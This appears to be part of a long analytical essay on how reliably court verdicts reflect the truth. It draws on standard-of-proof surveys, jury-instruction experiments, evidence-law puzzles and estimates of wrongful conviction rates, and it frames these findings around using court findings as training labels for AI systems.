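For a calibrated court, the standard of proof sets only an upper limit on the error rate among findings against the defendant. The actual rate depends on the mix of cases. The civil court is wrong in a quarter of its findings, although its standard allows almost half. The criminal court is wrong in 5% of its convictions, although its standard allows 9%. If the probability that the defendant was liable were 0.55 in all 1,000 cases, the civil court would be wrong in 450 of them. If it were 0.95 in all of them, the court would be wrong in 50.

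The stricter standard also produces more mistakes overall, because it avoids 225 false findings against defendants but adds 275 false acquittals. A threshold of 0.5 is best for someone who only wants accurate labels and counts every error equally, but criminal courts deliberately use a higher one.

A developer who took labels from the stricter court would get "true" labels that are right 95% of the time. If the developer also labelled acquittals "false", those labels would be right only 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. The civil court's 1,000 labels are all "true", so they don't distinguish the cases at 0.55 from those at 0.95. Training on them would push a model towards certainty in every case, including the 500 in which the court was barely persuaded.

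Blackstone's ratio compares how bad it is to convict an innocent person with how bad it is to acquit a guilty one. How many of each mistake a court makes also depends on the cases it hears. People often read the ratio as a forecast of how many guilty people will go free for each innocent person convicted. McCauliff does so when she writes that a 95% standard means a preference for letting twenty guilty people go free before convicting one innocent person, and a 99% standard a hundred. In the example, there are 11 false acquittals for each false conviction, which is close to Blackstone's ten by coincidence. If all 1,000 cases had a 0.95 probability of guilt, the same court would convict 50 innocent people and acquit nobody.

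All of this assumes that courts are calibrated, and the Post Office cases show how that assumption can fail. Jurors who were 95% sure that a sub-postmaster was a thief had no way of knowing about the software faults. If a court's confidence is misplaced, the standard of proof no longer sets a ceiling on the chance of error. Whether real courts are close to calibrated has to be studied empirically, because it can't be inferred from the standard of proof.

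### The numbers people attach to the standards

Courts express standards of proof in words, and judges mostly resist turning them into numbers, but researchers have asked for numbers in surveys. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) compared answers from about 350 American judges, surveyed by mail, with those of 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students. The jurors and students first listened to a recorded homicide trial and deliberated in small groups. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal judge in 1981, and 171 of them put a percentage on reasonable doubt. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

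| Who answered | Average for beyond reasonable doubt | Average for preponderance |
|---|---|---|
| Judges (Simon and Mahan) | 89% | 61% |
| Jurors (Simon and Mahan) | 79% | 77% |
| Students (Simon and Mahan) | 89% | 76% |
| Federal judges (McCauliff) | 90% | 56% |
| Mostly state trial judges (*Legal Standards By The Numbers*) | 90% | 54% |

The judges' answers are stable across four decades and close to what the formula gives for Blackstone's ratio. An average of 90% implies that a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal.

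The jurors' answers are harder to reconcile with the law. An average of 79% implies that a false conviction is less than four times as bad as a false acquittal. More surprisingly, the jurors made almost no distinction between the two standards. If civil juries find against a defendant only when they are 77% sure, a jury's finding against a company would be more reliable than the legal standard suggests, and more people with good claims would lose. A developer would then have reason to record whether a judge or a jury decided each civil case.

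Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. In Simon and Mahan's experiment, 25 of the 69 jurors said they would need to be completely certain to convict, while 11 said that a five-in-ten chance or less would be enough. The jurors' typical threshold also depended on the crime, with a median of 95% for murder and 75% for petty theft, although the legal standard is the same for both. The judges in the 2016 survey agreed much more closely on the standards used at trial, but disagreed widely about "probable cause", the test for an arrest or search. The standard deviation of their answers, which measures spread around the average, was 16.6 points for probable cause and 7.0 for reasonable doubt. An arrest warrant is therefore a much vaguer statement about guilt than a conviction.

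Some judges' answers about standards of proof cannot describe how they decide cases. In McCauliff's survey, 21 judges equated reasonable doubt with 100% certainty. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, had already pointed out that a court applying that standard would never convict anyone. When he polled the judges of his own district in 1978, the nine who gave a figure for reasonable doubt chose between 76% and 95%.

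Simon and Mahan's experiment is rare evidence of a gap between the confidence jurors say they require and the confidence they accept. Before deliberating, half of the jurors gave a verdict and then estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. Those who voted to convict put it at 78% on average. The other half estimated the probability first, and those who then voted to convict had put it at 68% on average. These averages rest on about 19 and 12 people, so the exact figures mean little, but they do show people voting "guilty" at levels of confidence far below what judges say the standard requires.

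An American appeal court relied on these surveys in *In re As.H.* (2004). A robbery victim in Washington, D.C., had rated her certainty that she had identified the right youth at "seven or eight" out of ten, and there was no other evidence against him. The court reversed the finding of guilt, citing Simon and Mahan's evidence that judges set the standard higher than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority's comparison was loose, because a witness's confidence is not the probability of guilt, and a careful witness who says "seven" may be right more often than a careless one who says "ten".

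Judges in England and Wales tell jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt, and generally do not explain the word. *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, 2022) describes a survey in which the legal scholar Michael Zander asked members of the public what probability would make them sure. Three quarters wanted at least 90%, while 5% would have accepted less than 70%. In an interview published by Oxford University Press (2018), Adrian Keane put the range across studies at 51% to 92%.

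McKeown, Keane and Stares (2025), in *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof*, surveyed 1,152 people eligible for jury service. According to New Law Journal's *How sure is ‘sure’ enough?* (2026), 76% thought jurors had to be "absolutely certain", 10% thought "probable" was enough, and 51% thought any doubt at all required an acquittal. Only 5% correctly identified both the level of probability and the kind of doubt that matters. In New Law Journal's *How sure is ‘sure’?* (2026), Zander notes that about half the public in his own research had also demanded 100% certainty.

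The American jurors who voted to convict at 68% or 78% are a reason not to take these answers literally. If taken literally, the answers would suggest that English juries acquit far too readily. McKeown also concedes that none of the respondents were real jurors who had sat through a trial. The surveys are good evidence that people disagree about what the standard means, but they only weakly indicate how sure juries must be before they convict.

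Courts in continental Europe describe the criminal standard as a state of mind. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) explain that the judge must have an *intime conviction*, a deep personal conviction of guilt, which comparative lawyers generally treat as equivalent to proof beyond reasonable doubt. At least in principle, German civil judges must also be convinced that a disputed fact is true, and a balance of probability is not enough. A German civil judgment therefore implies more certainty than an American one, and pooling the two under one label in a dataset would lose that difference.

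### Does the wording change the verdict?

Appeal courts take the wording of the standard seriously. *The beyond a reasonable doubt standard of proof* recounts that in *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled for a man on death row because the trial judge had described reasonable doubt in terms such as "grave uncertainty". Jurors might have thought they needed a stronger doubt to acquit than the law requires.

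Classic experiments suggest that jurors barely notice most changes in the wording of a standard. The psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) gave mock jurors the civil, intermediate and criminal standards. Stricter standards did not reduce findings against the defendant when jurors heard the legal definitions, but they did when jurors heard the standards as 51%, 71% and 91%. Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), reached the same conclusion and found that adding numbers to the legal definitions also worked. She thought numbers helped because everyone knows where 71% lies between 0 and 100.

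If real juries behave like this, "liable" and "guilty" verdicts may differ less in certainty than the law intends. Giving jurors numbers may not fix this. Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, found that Canadian mock jurors set aside the civil standard even when the standard and the evidence were clear and precise.

Dhami and colleagues reported that wording alone had a large effect. They recruited 200 people eligible for jury service from a British pharmaceutical company and gave each person one of four instructions, two of which resembled instructions used in American states. One of these two described proof that would make a reasonable person "willing to act" in life's most important affairs, and its readers put the standard at 89% on average. The other described a doubt that would make a reasonable person "hesitate to act", and its readers put the standard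 at 40% on average. American courts generally prefer the "hesitate to act" version, which Dhami and colleagues concluded was more likely to lead to false convictions.

The 40% may understate the standard people had in mind, because the two groups answered different questions. The first group was asked how much proof would make them willing to convict, and the second how much doubt would make them hesitate, so an answer of 10% from the second group describes a strict standard. A second measure, which asked people to rate how well each percentage fitted the phrase, gave a smaller gap, 95% against 79%, but had the same ambiguity. Answers in the second group varied enormously, as one would expect if some people were reporting doubt and others certainty. The study is stronger evidence that the "hesitate" wording confuses people than that it lowers the standard.

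Experiments that count verdicts avoid this problem. One pair of them tested an instruction from Wisconsin that tells jurors "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* reports that in the first experiment, 16% of mock jurors convicted after a proper instruction on reasonable doubt, compared with 29% of those who also heard the Wisconsin wording. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* adds that jurors who heard that wording convicted at about the same rate as those who received no instruction on reasonable doubt. One of the researchers was a Wisconsin defence lawyer who was campaigning to change the instruction, but the difference in verdicts is large and the second experiment repeated it.

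If a criminal jury searched for the truth instead of asking whether guilt was proved beyond a reasonable doubt, its convictions would be less reliable as truth labels. Jurors would be deciding which side's account was more likely, as they do in civil cases. Acquittals would probably be more informative, since fewer of them would involve people the jury thought guilty.

More recent work has not settled how much wording matters. In *An experimental exploration of reasonable doubt*, a preregistered study, Aimone, Hudja and colleagues (2023) measured how much evidence people needed before they would convict. People behaved similarly under Wisconsin's definition, West Virginia's very different one and no definition. The researchers suggest that people bring their own idea of reasonable doubt and that instructions do not change it. By contrast, *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds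 and guilt perception*, a study of 896 Americans, found that Colorado's newer reference to a "real possibility" of innocence made jurors more confident of guilt. More than a third thought the phrase meant that the defence had to prove something.

Some real jurors have the same misunderstanding as those in the experiments. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* cites interviews with jurors in Wyoming, a state that leaves reasonable doubt undefined. Nearly a third of them believed that once the prosecution had presented some evidence, the defendant had to persuade them of his innocence.

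### Blue buses and gatecrashers

Two well-known puzzles suggest that a standard of proof is more than a probability that a court must reach. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with a bus that causes an injury. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says that it was a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of error is 30% in both versions, yet a court will normally accept the eyewitness's testimony and refuse to hold the company liable on its market share alone.

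In the second puzzle, only ten of a stadium's thousand spectators bought tickets. If the owners sue a spectator called John and know nothing else about him, there is a 99% chance that he is a gatecrasher. That passes even the criminal threshold, yet most people think it would be wrong to find against him. They would accept a video of John climbing the fence, even if it were no more reliable than the statistic. Nesson's prisoners in the yard raise the same difficulty. Courts are not perfectly consistent about this. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan appeal court let a claim rest largely on the fact that Hertz owned 90% of the yellow trucks that carried its logo.

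These refusals matter for labels because a court that rejects a statistic must still rule for someone. If the injured person's only evidence is the company's market share, the Blue Bus Company wins because of a rule about evidence. A developer who then labeled "the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company" as false would be wrong in 70% of such cases.

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of evidence with a property called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. From the odds alone, you can be almost certain that it lost, but you would believe that even if it had won. If you instead see in a newspaper that other numbers won, your belief is sensitive, because the paper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won.

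The same test distinguishes the two bus cases. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. A DNA match passes the test, even though experts describe it with statistics, because an innocent person's DNA would probably not have matched.

Sensitivity matters for training data. If courts decided every case on market share, they would give every accident in town the same label, "it was a Blue Bus". The labels would be right 70% of the time, but a model could learn nothing from them about any particular accident, and all the errors would fall on accidents that other companies caused. Testimony from an eyewitness who is wrong just as often would at least depend on which bus was there.

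The idea also helps explain what went wrong in the Post Office cases. The evidence against each sub-postmaster came from that person's own branch accounts, so it looked individual. But where a bug had caused the shortfall, Horizon would have shown the same figures whether or not anyone had stolen money. A finding can therefore rest on evidence about the defendant and still fail the test, and neither the judge nor a later reader of the judgment may be able to tell.

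Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. System A convicts only on evidence that philosophers would approve of, while System B convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing A would be a kind of fetishism. They distrust statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. If a court will find against John because of the attendance figures, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. They later say in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* that only the argument from incentives, not the one about knowledge, supports conclusions about what evidence law should be.

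If they are right, courts give up some accuracy to influence how people behave, which is a good reason but doesn't apply to someone labeling past events. A developer should then care how often findings are correct, as the parent in the example does, and expect courts to reject some claims that are probably true.

### Proof of several things at once

A civil claim usually has several elements, and the claimant must prove each one. In a negligence case, for example, an injured cyclist may have to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the jury thinks each element is 60% likely and that the two are independent. Each passes the civil standard, so the cyclist should win. But the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the claim as a whole is probably false. With three independent elements, each 60% likely, the chance that all are true falls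 to about 22%.

Philosophers call this the conjunction problem. It shrinks if the elements tend to be true together. The chance that both of the cyclist's elements are true could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how they are related. Courts could avoid the problem by applying the standard to the claim as a whole. Two independent elements would then each need a probability of about 71%, and three would each need about 79%, so how hard a claim was to win would depend on how many elements the law happened to list. Criminal cases have the same problem on a smaller scale, since two independent elements at 92% have a combined probability of only 85%.

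A developer therefore gets more reliable "true" labels by splitting a judgment into a finding on each element than by summarising the whole claim in one sentence. In the cyclist's case, "the driver was careless" has a 60% chance of being true, while "the driver carelessly caused the injury" has a 36% chance. When the claimant loses, a "false" label is more reliable for the whole claim than for any one element. One failed element defeats the claim, so the defendant may still well have been careless, and a jury that gives no reasons does not reveal which element failed.

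### Verdicts as a choice between stories

The American evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think these puzzles arise from a false picture of how trials work. On their account, known as relative plausibility, jurors compare the explanations the two sides offer, rather than assigning a probability to each element and checking it against a number. In a civil case, the side with the more plausible explanation wins. In a criminal case, the jury should convict if there is a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty and no plausible one on which the defendant is innocent.

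This removes much of the conjunction problem, because the jury compares one complete story with another. The cyclist's account may need two things to be true, but the driver's may need three. It also suggests why the gatecrasher statistic seems inadequate, since the figure describes the crowd and doesn't explain how John got in. Allen presents this as a description of real courts. In *Critical Method for the Evaluation of Evidence* (2022), a reply to critics, he argues that legal systems are complex and adaptive, and that much philosophical work on proof is of little use for understanding the American one.

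If Allen and Pardo are right, a claimant can win a civil case even when the claim is not more likely than not to be true. Suppose the claimant's story has a 40% chance of being true, the defendant's has 20%, and the remaining 40% covers possibilities neither side raised. The claimant should win on a straight comparison, but labeling the claimant's story "true" would probably be wrong. Defenders of the account can reply that jurors may consider other explanations and that a side may offer several at once. But this moves the comparison closer to asking whether the claim is more likely than not, and the old puzzles begin to return.

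The theory does fit a worry practising lawyers have about criminal trials. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* criticises instructions that invite jurors to weigh a theory of guilt against a theory of innocence, because jurors may convict when the theory of guilt is the better of the two, even if it is weak. This is especially dangerous for an innocent defendant, who often "knows nothing about the crime" and so has no rival account to offer, whereas a guilty defendant knows what happened and can build a story around it.

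On this view, a label's reliability depends partly on what the losing side was able to say. A contested judgment is good evidence against a serious alternative that the court examined and rejected, whereas a default judgment rests on one side's unanswered account. Castleton's case lay somewhere between the two. He correctly blamed the computer system, but he had no lawyer and no access to the records that would have made his explanation plausible.

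## Exonerations, DNA retesting and prisoner surveys

To check a conviction against what happened, researchers need evidence that the trial court did not have, such as a DNA profile, another person's confession or the prisoner's own anonymous account. Their estimates of how often American courts convict people who did not commit the crime range from about 1 in 3,000 convictions to about 1 in 9. Much of that variation arises because they studied different crimes and defined false convictions differently.

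### Why exonerations do not add up to an error rate

In *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), a death penalty case, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. He took the figure from a newspaper article by Joshua Marquis, an elected prosecutor in Oregon. Zalman and Norris (2021) explain Marquis's calculation in *Measuring Innocence*, a review of the published American estimates. The law professor Samuel Gross and others had listed 340 exonerations from 1989 to 2003, cases in which officials cleared a convicted person after new evidence of innocence. Marquis assumed the true number of innocent prisoners was 4,000 and divided it by the 15 million felony convictions in the same years.

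Scalia's figure compares two different groups, even though the 4,000 is more than ten times the number of known cases. The exonerations were mostly for murder and rape, which account for less than 2% of felony convictions, while the 15 million include burglary, car theft and drug possession. If all 4,000 innocent people were in prison for murder or rape, the error rate for those crimes would be at least 1.3%, about fifty times Scalia's figure. The 1.3% is not a good estimate either, because Marquis had no evidence for the 4,000.

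Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call the 0.027% claim "silly". Most false convictions never come to light, because nobody looks for them. About 95% of American felony convictions rest on negotiated guilty pleas, which courts accept in routine hearings without evidence. Few of those defendants have a lawyer afterwards, and any appeals seldom concern guilt. Death sentences, by contrast, make up less than 0.1% of prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Greater scrutiny surely explains much of that gap.

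The National Registry of Exonerations, which three American universities run, counts 3,646 exonerations from 1989 through 2024 in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Its next report, quoted in *April 14* by the former Toronto Star journalist Harold Levy (2026), gives 97 for 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. The low total is poor evidence that courts are improving, because the registry keeps finding cases it had missed. It first reported 147 exonerations for 2024 and later raised the total to 158.

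In 31 of the 97 cases for 2025, there had been no crime. Investigators may have mistaken an accident or a suicide for murder, or an accuser may have made the story up. These cases are worse for a training set than convictions of the wrong person, because they make more labels wrong. The label on "the victim was murdered" is still right if a court convicts the wrong man of a real murder, but if the death was an accident, that label is wrong too, and so is any label about motive.

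Yearly exoneration totals depend heavily on which cases people investigate. The highest recent total, in 2022, included 105 exonerations for drug crimes, 99 of them in the county that contains Chicago. Most of the Chicago cases involved one police sergeant, Ronald Watts, whose team planted drugs and weapons on people. An earlier peak came from Houston, where scores of people had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory reported that the substances were legal. In a county where the laboratory stops testing once someone pleads guilty, the same mistakes would go undetected. In 2024, 63% of exonerations involved an innocence organisation or a prosecutor's unit for reviewing old convictions, so courts in places without either will tend to look more accurate than they are.

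### Death sentences

Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because they come closest to being a group of convictions in which most errors eventually come to light. Almost all death sentences follow a jury trial, courts review them repeatedly, and the prisoners generally have lawyers for as long as they stay on death row.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 through 2004. Of these, 117, or 1.6%, were exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004. The share who were innocent must be higher. Many of the prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two, and exoneration took about ten years on average. Another 2,675 had left death row without being exonerated, usually for a life sentence. Most of the search for evidence of innocence stopped at that point, and prisoners no longer facing execution were exonerated at about one eighth of the previous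 rate.

The researchers therefore estimated how many people would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. Suppose a state sentences 1,000 people to death. In the first ten years it exonerates 10 of them and moves 490 to life imprisonment, which leaves 500 on death row. In the next ten years it exonerates 10 of those 500. The raw exoneration rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. But someone who stayed on death row throughout had a 1% chance of exoneration in the first decade and a 2% chance in the second, so their combined chance was 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%.

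With the real dates, the same kind of calculation gives 4.1% for prisoners who remain under threat for 21.4 years. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation, is 2.8% to 5.2%.

This calculation assumes that people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubt that. They expect fewer innocent people among the executed, because lawyers and judges look hardest for innocence as an execution approaches. They expect more among those resentenced to life, because judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt often spare the prisoner's life. When they assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, the estimate rose slightly, to 4.4%. If resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated only at the average rate, the same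 arithmetic would give about 3.3%. The claim that 4.1% is conservative therefore depends on how often officials spare people they suspect are innocent, and the evidence for that practice is mostly anecdotal.

Some exonerated people may be guilty. The estimate would fall to 3.7% if a tenth of them were, and to 3.3% if a fifth were. The estimate could also be too low, because it treats as guilty all 216 prisoners who had spent more than 21.4 years on death row without exoneration. An error rate of 3% to 5% seems reasonable for defendants sentenced to death.

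These convictions had nearly every safeguard the American system offers, including a jury, the strictest standard of proof and years of review. Other convictions are not necessarily less reliable. Gross and colleagues warn against applying their figure to other crimes, and suggest that murder cases may be unusually prone to error because police and prosecutors pursue killings even when the evidence is weak. But they argue that innocent people are probably more common among those convicted of capital murder who were never sentenced to death, because jurors who still have some doubt about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment instead.

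### Virginia's stored samples

DNA retesting can find errors that nobody has complained about. In the 1970s and 1980s, Virginia's policy was to destroy almost all forensic evidence once a case was over. But Mary Jane Burton, a serologist (someone who analyses blood and other body fluids), and the people she trained attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files, which survived. Decades later, after DNA from a few of these files had cleared prisoners, the state set out to test the rest, whether or not the convicted person claimed to be innocent.

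The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, analysed the results twice. Its 2012 study covered 715 convictions for murder or sexual assault between 1973 and 1987. Many old samples gave no usable DNA, so the researchers separately counted "determinate" results, those that showed whether the convicted person could have been the source. Of 422 sexual assault convictions, 227 had determinate results, and in 33 of those the DNA excluded the convicted person in a way that supported innocence. That is 8% of the 422 convictions but 15% of the 227. Using 8% as the rate of wrongful conviction assumes that every conviction the tests could not resolve was correct, while using 15% assumes that those convictions were wrong as often as the others.

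A DNA exclusion does not always mean innocence, since the DNA may have come from a sexual partner or a second attacker. The 2012 study relied mostly on laboratory files, which often left out such details, so Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, sought the original court files from 56 courthouses. In one case, they learned that a co-defendant had testified that both men took part in the rape, that the convicted man had confessed to attempted rape, and that he might have been impotent at the time. They no longer counted the absence of his DNA as support for his innocence. They still counted the DNA as support for innocence in another case, where a man who had pleaded guilty to statutory rape had at first denied any contact with the victim, and she had been unsure when she picked him out of a line-up. In all, they removed 14 convictions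 from the list of those where DNA supported innocence, and added none based on the court files.

This left 29 of 231 sexual assault convictions with determinate results, or 12.6%. Tests were more likely to resolve cases with newer samples and cases where the most serious conviction was for a sex crime rather than murder, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of case that tests seldom resolved. If tests resolved only a third of the older murder cases, for instance, each resolved case would count three times. The weighted estimate for all 430 sexual assault convictions was 11.6%.

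Walsh and colleagues call this an upper bound because some of the 29 may be guilty. The court files were less useful than they had hoped. For 15 of the 31 convictions that stayed on the list, including two murder cases outside the sexual assault group, they found either no file or nothing relevant in it. The numbers are also small, so chance alone could put the unweighted rate anywhere from roughly 8% to 17%.

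The law professor Paul Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* (2018), objects that police may have sent Burton evidence mainly when identity was in dispute, and that she may have kept cuttings mainly when she expected to testify. He also questions why the second study added five known exonerations that were missing from the first. He could not check the Urban Institute's judgments in the other cases because it withheld the names. Walsh and colleagues report that the laboratory assigned cases to serologists at random. Burton's cases should therefore resemble her colleagues', but cases with laboratory evidence may still differ from other rape cases. They added the five exonerations because these belonged to the same group of convictions but had been tested earlier. If all five were sexual assault cases, leaving them out would lower the 12.6% only to 10.6%.

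In 2023 the podcast *Admissible* broadcast a former colleague's allegations that Burton had altered or misreported test results, and Virginia's forensic authorities began to review her cases. The DNA findings do not depend on her readings, because other laboratories tested the cuttings. However, she could have put a cutting in the wrong file, which could make a guilty person look innocent. And if her mistakes helped to convict innocent people, the rate could be accurate for her cases but too high for places with a more careful laboratory.

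The Virginia estimate is best read as a high figure for an error-prone kind of case, sexual assault before DNA testing. Police can now test a sample before trial, which should prevent many of these errors. A developer would therefore have reason to trust a 1980 rape conviction less than a 2020 one as evidence of who the attacker was.

### Asking prisoners

Exonerations and stored DNA samples come mostly from murder and rape cases. Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway (2018), in *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, covered a much wider range of crimes by asking people entering one state's prisons how far they had been involved in the offence they were convicted of. The survey was anonymous, so a false claim of innocence could not help anyone's appeal. The researchers estimated from the answers that 6% of the convictions were false.

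Prisoners can lie even when they have nothing to gain, so the researchers compared the answers they could verify, such as the type of conviction, with the prison system's overall records. For claims that no record could settle, they used a statistical test and estimated that prisoners falsely claimed innocence in 2% of cases. The great majority of prisoners did not claim to be completely innocent, which is some reason to take seriously those who did.

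The rate varies widely by crime, from 2% for drunk driving to 40% for rape. Breath and blood tests leave little room to dispute a drunk-driving charge. In many of the rape cases, the prisoner probably agreed that sex had occurred but said it was consensual. Some of these men may have been telling the truth, while others may have lied or deceived themselves. DNA cannot show whether sex was consensual, so the Virginia method would not detect errors in these cases either. The 40% figure is better evidence of how often rape convictions depend on disputed consent than of how often they are wrong.

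The survey also missed everyone whose sentence did not involve prison. Most minor convictions fall into that group, and hardly anyone reinvestigates them.

### Cassell's much lower estimate

Cassell, a former clerk to Scalia, argues that the error rate for violent crimes is about 0.031%, with a likely range from half to double that. He builds on a formula by Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan, who start with the error rate at trial and work out the rate for guilty pleas from it:

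error rate for pleas = error rate at trial × (false pleas ÷ false trial convictions) × (all trial convictions ÷ all pleas).

Allen and Laudan assumed that 5% of trial convictions were false and that there were 16 trial convictions for every 84 guilty pleas. Of 200 people exonerated by DNA evidence, 9 had pleaded guilty and 191 had gone to trial. The error rate for pleas is then 0.05 × 9/191 × 16/84, or about 0.045%, and the rate across all convictions is 0.84%.

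Cassell thinks even this is far too high. The 5% came from the law professor Michael Risinger, who studied death sentences for murders that included rape. Risinger found 11 DNA exonerations among such sentences from 1982 to 1989, which he reduced to 10.5 in case one was mistaken. He estimated that about 319 of the cases had testable DNA, which gives an error rate of 3.3%, and suggested 5% as a likely maximum. Cassell replies that police are most likely to arrest the wrong person in these cases, because a stranger committed the crime and the victim is dead. About three quarters of arrests for violent crime are for aggravated assault, and the victim of an assault can often name the attacker at once. Cassell therefore starts from 3.3%, lowers it for ordinary violent crimes and for better forensic science, and then averages in the guilty pleas.

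He is right, and Gross and colleagues agree, that a rate from one kind of crime does not carry over to another. But two of his other choices lower the estimate for reasons that have little to do with the accuracy of courts.

His treatment of guilty pleas depends on exonerations, so it has the same weakness as Scalia's figure. If 9 of 200 exonerated people had pleaded guilty, innocent people may seldom plead guilty, or those who do may seldom have their cases reexamined. The Houston drug cases suggest that the second explanation matters a good deal. Zalman and Norris recount Risinger's related complaint that Allen and Laudan never clearly defined which convictions their rate covered and treated a snapshot of fast-changing exoneration data as a fixed ratio.

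Cassell also counts only convictions of the wrong person, or for an event that never took place. By that definition, he says, the error rate for manslaughter is 0.0% when the defendant admits the killing. His count excludes cases where a jury rejects a true claim of self-defence or wrongly decides that a woman did not consent to sex. This definition would suit some truth labels but not others. When a defendant admits firing a gun, the label on "he fired the gun" is almost certainly correct, but the label on "he murdered the man" could still be false, and Cassell's rate does not include that error.

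Zalman and Norris place Cassell among sceptics who repeat Marquis's basic mistake "in more elaborate forms". They observe that liberal scholars such as Gross tend to find higher rates than conservatives such as Cassell, but they think careful methods and criticism can limit this bias. They doubt that anyone can measure a single national rate of false convictions, because nobody has a full count of them and American courts do not keep consistent records of all convictions. The studies that start from a defined set of cases, including those from Virginia, give rates between 1.4% and 15%, all for very serious crimes.

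That range is more useful to a developer than Cassell's figure, but only for labels from similar cases. Of these studies, only the prisoner survey looked directly for errors in the assault, theft and drug cases that make up most of the work of criminal courts, and it had to rely on what the prisoners said.

### Where the errors cluster

The registry also records what went wrong in each case. Most exonerations have several causes, so the shares for 2024 add up to far more than 100%:

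| Cause | Exonerations in 2024 (of 147) |
|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 106 (72%) |
| Official misconduct | 104 (71%) |
| Inadequate legal defence | 48 (33%) |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 42 (29%) |
| Mistaken identification by a witness | 38 (26%) |
| False confession | 22 (15%) |

The 2025 figures are similar for misconduct, at 72%, but higher for forensic evidence, at 40%. Concealed evidence is the most common kind of misconduct. Officials failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defence in 55 of the 97 cases for 2025, according to the registry's report, as quoted in Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026). When evidence is concealed, the written record of the trial may look sound, as in the Post Office cases.

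False confessions are the leading cause of wrongful convictions in the European exoneration data for 2026, but they come last in the American table. Part of the difference may be due to which errors each legal system finds, because countries reopen old convictions under different rules. Even so, a developer who used the American table to decide which European convictions to distrust would probably distrust the wrong ones.

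The causes also vary by type of crime. Mistaken identification occurs almost entirely in crimes by strangers, since people rarely misidentify someone they know. Misconduct appeared in 79% of homicide exonerations in 2024, compared with 71% of all exonerations that year.

Sometimes the errors have a single source. Levy quotes the registry's account of six men convicted in Illinois of crimes connected with a 1987 stabbing in Chicago. Detective Reynaldo Guevara and his partner had used violence to extract false confessions and pressured witnesses into false identifications. DNA on the murder weapons later excluded all six men. The registry links more than 50 wrongful convictions to the two detectives. In a dataset, the six convictions would have seemed to confirm one another, as the sub-postmasters' convictions did.

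The errors are therefore systematic label noise, but a developer cannot use the table to work out how far to trust a given kind of evidence. The 15% figure is the share of exonerated people who had falsely confessed, not the share of confessions that are false. To calculate the second, a researcher would also need to know how many guilty people confess, and that number is very large. The table also includes only the errors that people discovered. DNA testing is good at exposing a mistaken identification in a rape by a stranger, but it can do little for someone convicted of fraud because a business partner lied.

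### An exoneration is also a legal finding

Gross and colleagues define an exoneration as an official determination that a convicted person is no longer legally culpable for the crime. They use exoneration as a substitute for innocence because no general method exists for establishing innocence. This makes the argument partly circular, since it measures court errors by the later decisions of courts and other officials.

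Some of those later decisions may be wrong. Cassell complains that the registry counts people who were acquitted at a second trial after a court overturned their convictions, although an acquittal may mean only that the evidence had weakened over the years. Exonerations are still probably more reliable than ordinary convictions, because officials are so reluctant to reopen a case. When Gross and colleagues wrote, they knew of one exonerated death row prisoner who had turned out to be guilty.

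Delay is a bigger problem for a dataset that follows official findings. A Minneapolis court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary in 1998 after a neighbour claimed to have seen him running from the house. The neighbour later admitted to Townsend in prison that he had committed the burglary himself and had named Townsend to mislead the police. Townsend left prison in 2007 but was not pardoned until July 2025. In Texas, Kerry Max Cook won a new trial for a murder for which he had twice been sentenced to death, and in 1999 he pleaded guilty in exchange for immediate release. Two months later, DNA pointed to another man. The state's highest criminal court did not declare Cook innocent until June 2024, so for 25 years a dataset based on official findings would have labelled him guilty despite the DNA evidence.

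DNA retesting and prisoner surveys offer a partial check on convictions that doesn't depend on a court changing its mind, but they replace the court's judgment with someone else's. In Virginia, five researchers read each file and agreed on whether the DNA supported innocence, while the survey relied on what prisoners were willing to write down.

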